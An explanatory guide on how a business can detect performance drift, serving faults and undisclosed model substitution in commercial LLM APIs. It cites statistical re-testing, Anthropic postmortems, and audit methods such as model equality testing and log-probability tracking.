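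Comparing a model's scores from two periods is valid only if both periods use the same test items. In April 2026, some users took lower benchmark results as confirmation that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, the researcher Paul Calcraft replied that the results came from different sets of tests, and that scores on the tests they shared differed only slightly.

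The shop should run the set at least twice on the same version before relying on it, to see how many answers change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for such chance changes, from the ChatGPT study. By comparison, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers to a counting task changed between March and June.

Even if the shop keeps its items private, it can't hide them from the provider that processes them.

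### How many items are enough?

Small re-test sets detect only large declines. If the two periods use independent samples, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% significance level is approximately:

items in each period = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the change. If the rate falls from 60% to 55%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,530 items.

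| Fall in accuracy | Items needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 60% to 55% | About 1,530 |
| 60% to 50% | About 385 |
| 60% to 40% | About 95 |

With only 100 items in each period, the shop would have about an 11% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%.

Asking the same questions each time usually reduces the number of questions needed, because the shop can ignore answers that stay the same. If 8% of answers go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5 points, and about 340 questions are enough to detect the drop. The reduction is smaller when many answers change in both directions.

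Frequent testing costs money. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an early project that collected ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. DailyBench, a later independent tracker, tested five models four times a day on a shortened benchmark. Chauvin et al. report that it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Faults that the provider's own tests missed

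Providers can afford much larger tests, but they also miss changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
| A wrong setting disrupted text generation | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code |
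| An update exposed a bug in a compiler, software that prepares programs to run on particular chips | The model sometimes lost its most probable next word |

The first fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

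A customer re-testing the model could easily have missed the early stage of the misrouting. Of 500 test questions, only about four would have gone to the wrong servers, so accuracy could have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points on average. Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. On Amazon's service, no more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, so a company that tested there would have learned little about quality on Anthropic's own API.

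Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the problem. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task could still succeed after a fault. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen them. Complaints rose in early August but at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's public incident notices, *Model output quality* (2025), date from September, weeks after the first fault.

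Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand, and blames only the three faults. This is the company's own account, but it is detailed and admits failures in testing. Anthropic promised to develop evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which can reveal a rare fault that hardly affects average accuracy.

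A similar problem occurred in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes in the company's products. The first was a lower default for how much the model reasons. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic made this change on 4 March because some users had extreme delays. The second was a change to stored data that made earlier reasoning disappear. The third, on 16 April, was an instruction to write less, which, combined with other changes, made the model worse at programming.

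Anthropic reports that it did not at first reproduce the problems in staff use or evaluations. It had resolved all three by 20 April. The API was unaffected, so a company that tested the model there would have found nothing wrong while its programmers struggled with Claude Code. Re-tests should use the same product, settings and platform as the people who depend on the model.

### Is it still the same model?

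A cheaper approach is to check whether the model has changed at all, without marking its answers right or wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of replies to the same prompts. To detect a change over time, the shop would save one set at qualification and collect the other later. The method counts how many positions in two replies contain the same token, which is a word or part of a word. It then calculates:

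distance = average similarity within the old replies + average similarity within the new replies − 2 × average similarity between old and new replies

Suppose two old replies match at 40% of positions on average, two new replies also match at 40%, and an old and a new reply match at 30%. The distance is then 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. If the model had not changed, the distance would be close to zero. A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the result.

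In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. Quantizing a model rounds its weights, and watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern that identifies its text as AI-generated. The test was much less likely to detect the mildest form of rounding.

Gao and her co-authors also checked 31 endpoints, each one provider's connection to one version of Meta's Llama, whose weights are public. Eleven differed from the originals, and each audit cost less than $1. One provider's version differed from the original about as much as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the tested providers, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company had no part in the work.

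A larger distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a programming test, the distance explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between pairs of endpoints. When an alarm goes off, the shop should run its re-test set to check whether the answers have become worse.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Log-probability tracking, the method in Chauvin and Le Merrer's 2025 paper, uses the probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely next tokens. The software sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the logarithms of these probabilities. It repeats this several times in each period and measures how far the averages have moved.

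The researchers altered five small models in 58 ways each, for example with a little extra training, and compared three methods for detecting the changes. The AUC in the table measures how well each method distinguishes changed models from unchanged ones. The cost is for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
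| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The margins of error for the first and last methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in overall AUC. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the results may differ for larger ones.

The low cost let the researchers check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They couldn't verify most of the suspected changes. Two providers declined to share details and two didn't reply. One suspected change was probably superficial, because the token labels changed while the probabilities stayed the same. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return the probabilities needed for these checks.

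*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the answer. Even a tiny change in the model's weights can break the tie. To find these prompts, the software sends each of many short random inputs three times at the lowest randomness setting and keeps those that produce different answers. It then samples 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a reference and compares later answers with them.

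The researchers use five prompts with three new answers each. If both tokens remain equally likely, all three answers to one prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen with all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks (0.25⁵). The method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while model equality testing reached 0.88 at $67. The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried, so the method can't monitor every endpoint.

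A separate 23-day trial of 53 endpoints found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

### Partial and disguised substitution

A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for this in models with public weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. The requests cost a few cents, and the test takes a few minutes of computing on the tester's own hardware. It also stayed within its false-alarm limit at all 26 honest endpoints, which matters because honest providers can run the same model in different ways.

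A reseller may also serve a different model from the one it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies model equality testing to three unofficial resellers. At one of them, answers from the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from the official models' answers. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't prove that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

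*KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's model with the official one by testing each near the limits of its knowledge. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its trial and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but with so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%. The method is designed to tolerate changes in instructions and settings, which helps it identify a different model, but the shop would need another test to detect changes like those that harmed Claude Code.

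### Pinned versions, change notices and re-testing

The shop can reduce these risks by asking for a pinned version, whose name should always refer to the same model. One such version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, showed no detectable change from June to December 2025 in the log-probability study. But the redirected Mistral model also had a version number in its name, so the shop should check what the provider promises. Pinning also doesn't prevent server faults.

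| Safeguard | What it can catch or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Planned replacement of the model | Server faults and changes to the surrounding product |
| Change notices | Changes that the provider knows about and announces | Undiscovered faults and unannounced changes |
| Re-testing at each release | Large declines in a new version | Small declines, rare faults and changes between releases |
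| Frequent tests for a changed model | Small changes, announced or not | Changes that leave the first token the same, such as a limit on reply length |

These safeguards work best together. A cheap test can run every hour and trigger the full re-test set when it detects a change. The log-probability study also recommends this combination. The shop should still run the full set on a schedule, in case the cheap test misses a change.

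Pinned versions also expire. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept its versions for only a few months and then required developers to update. The shop should ask for a contract that gives it enough notice to run the old and new versions on the same items, adjust its instructions and qualify the replacement before the old version disappears. After that, the shop can't roll back or collect new answers from the old version to find out what has changed.
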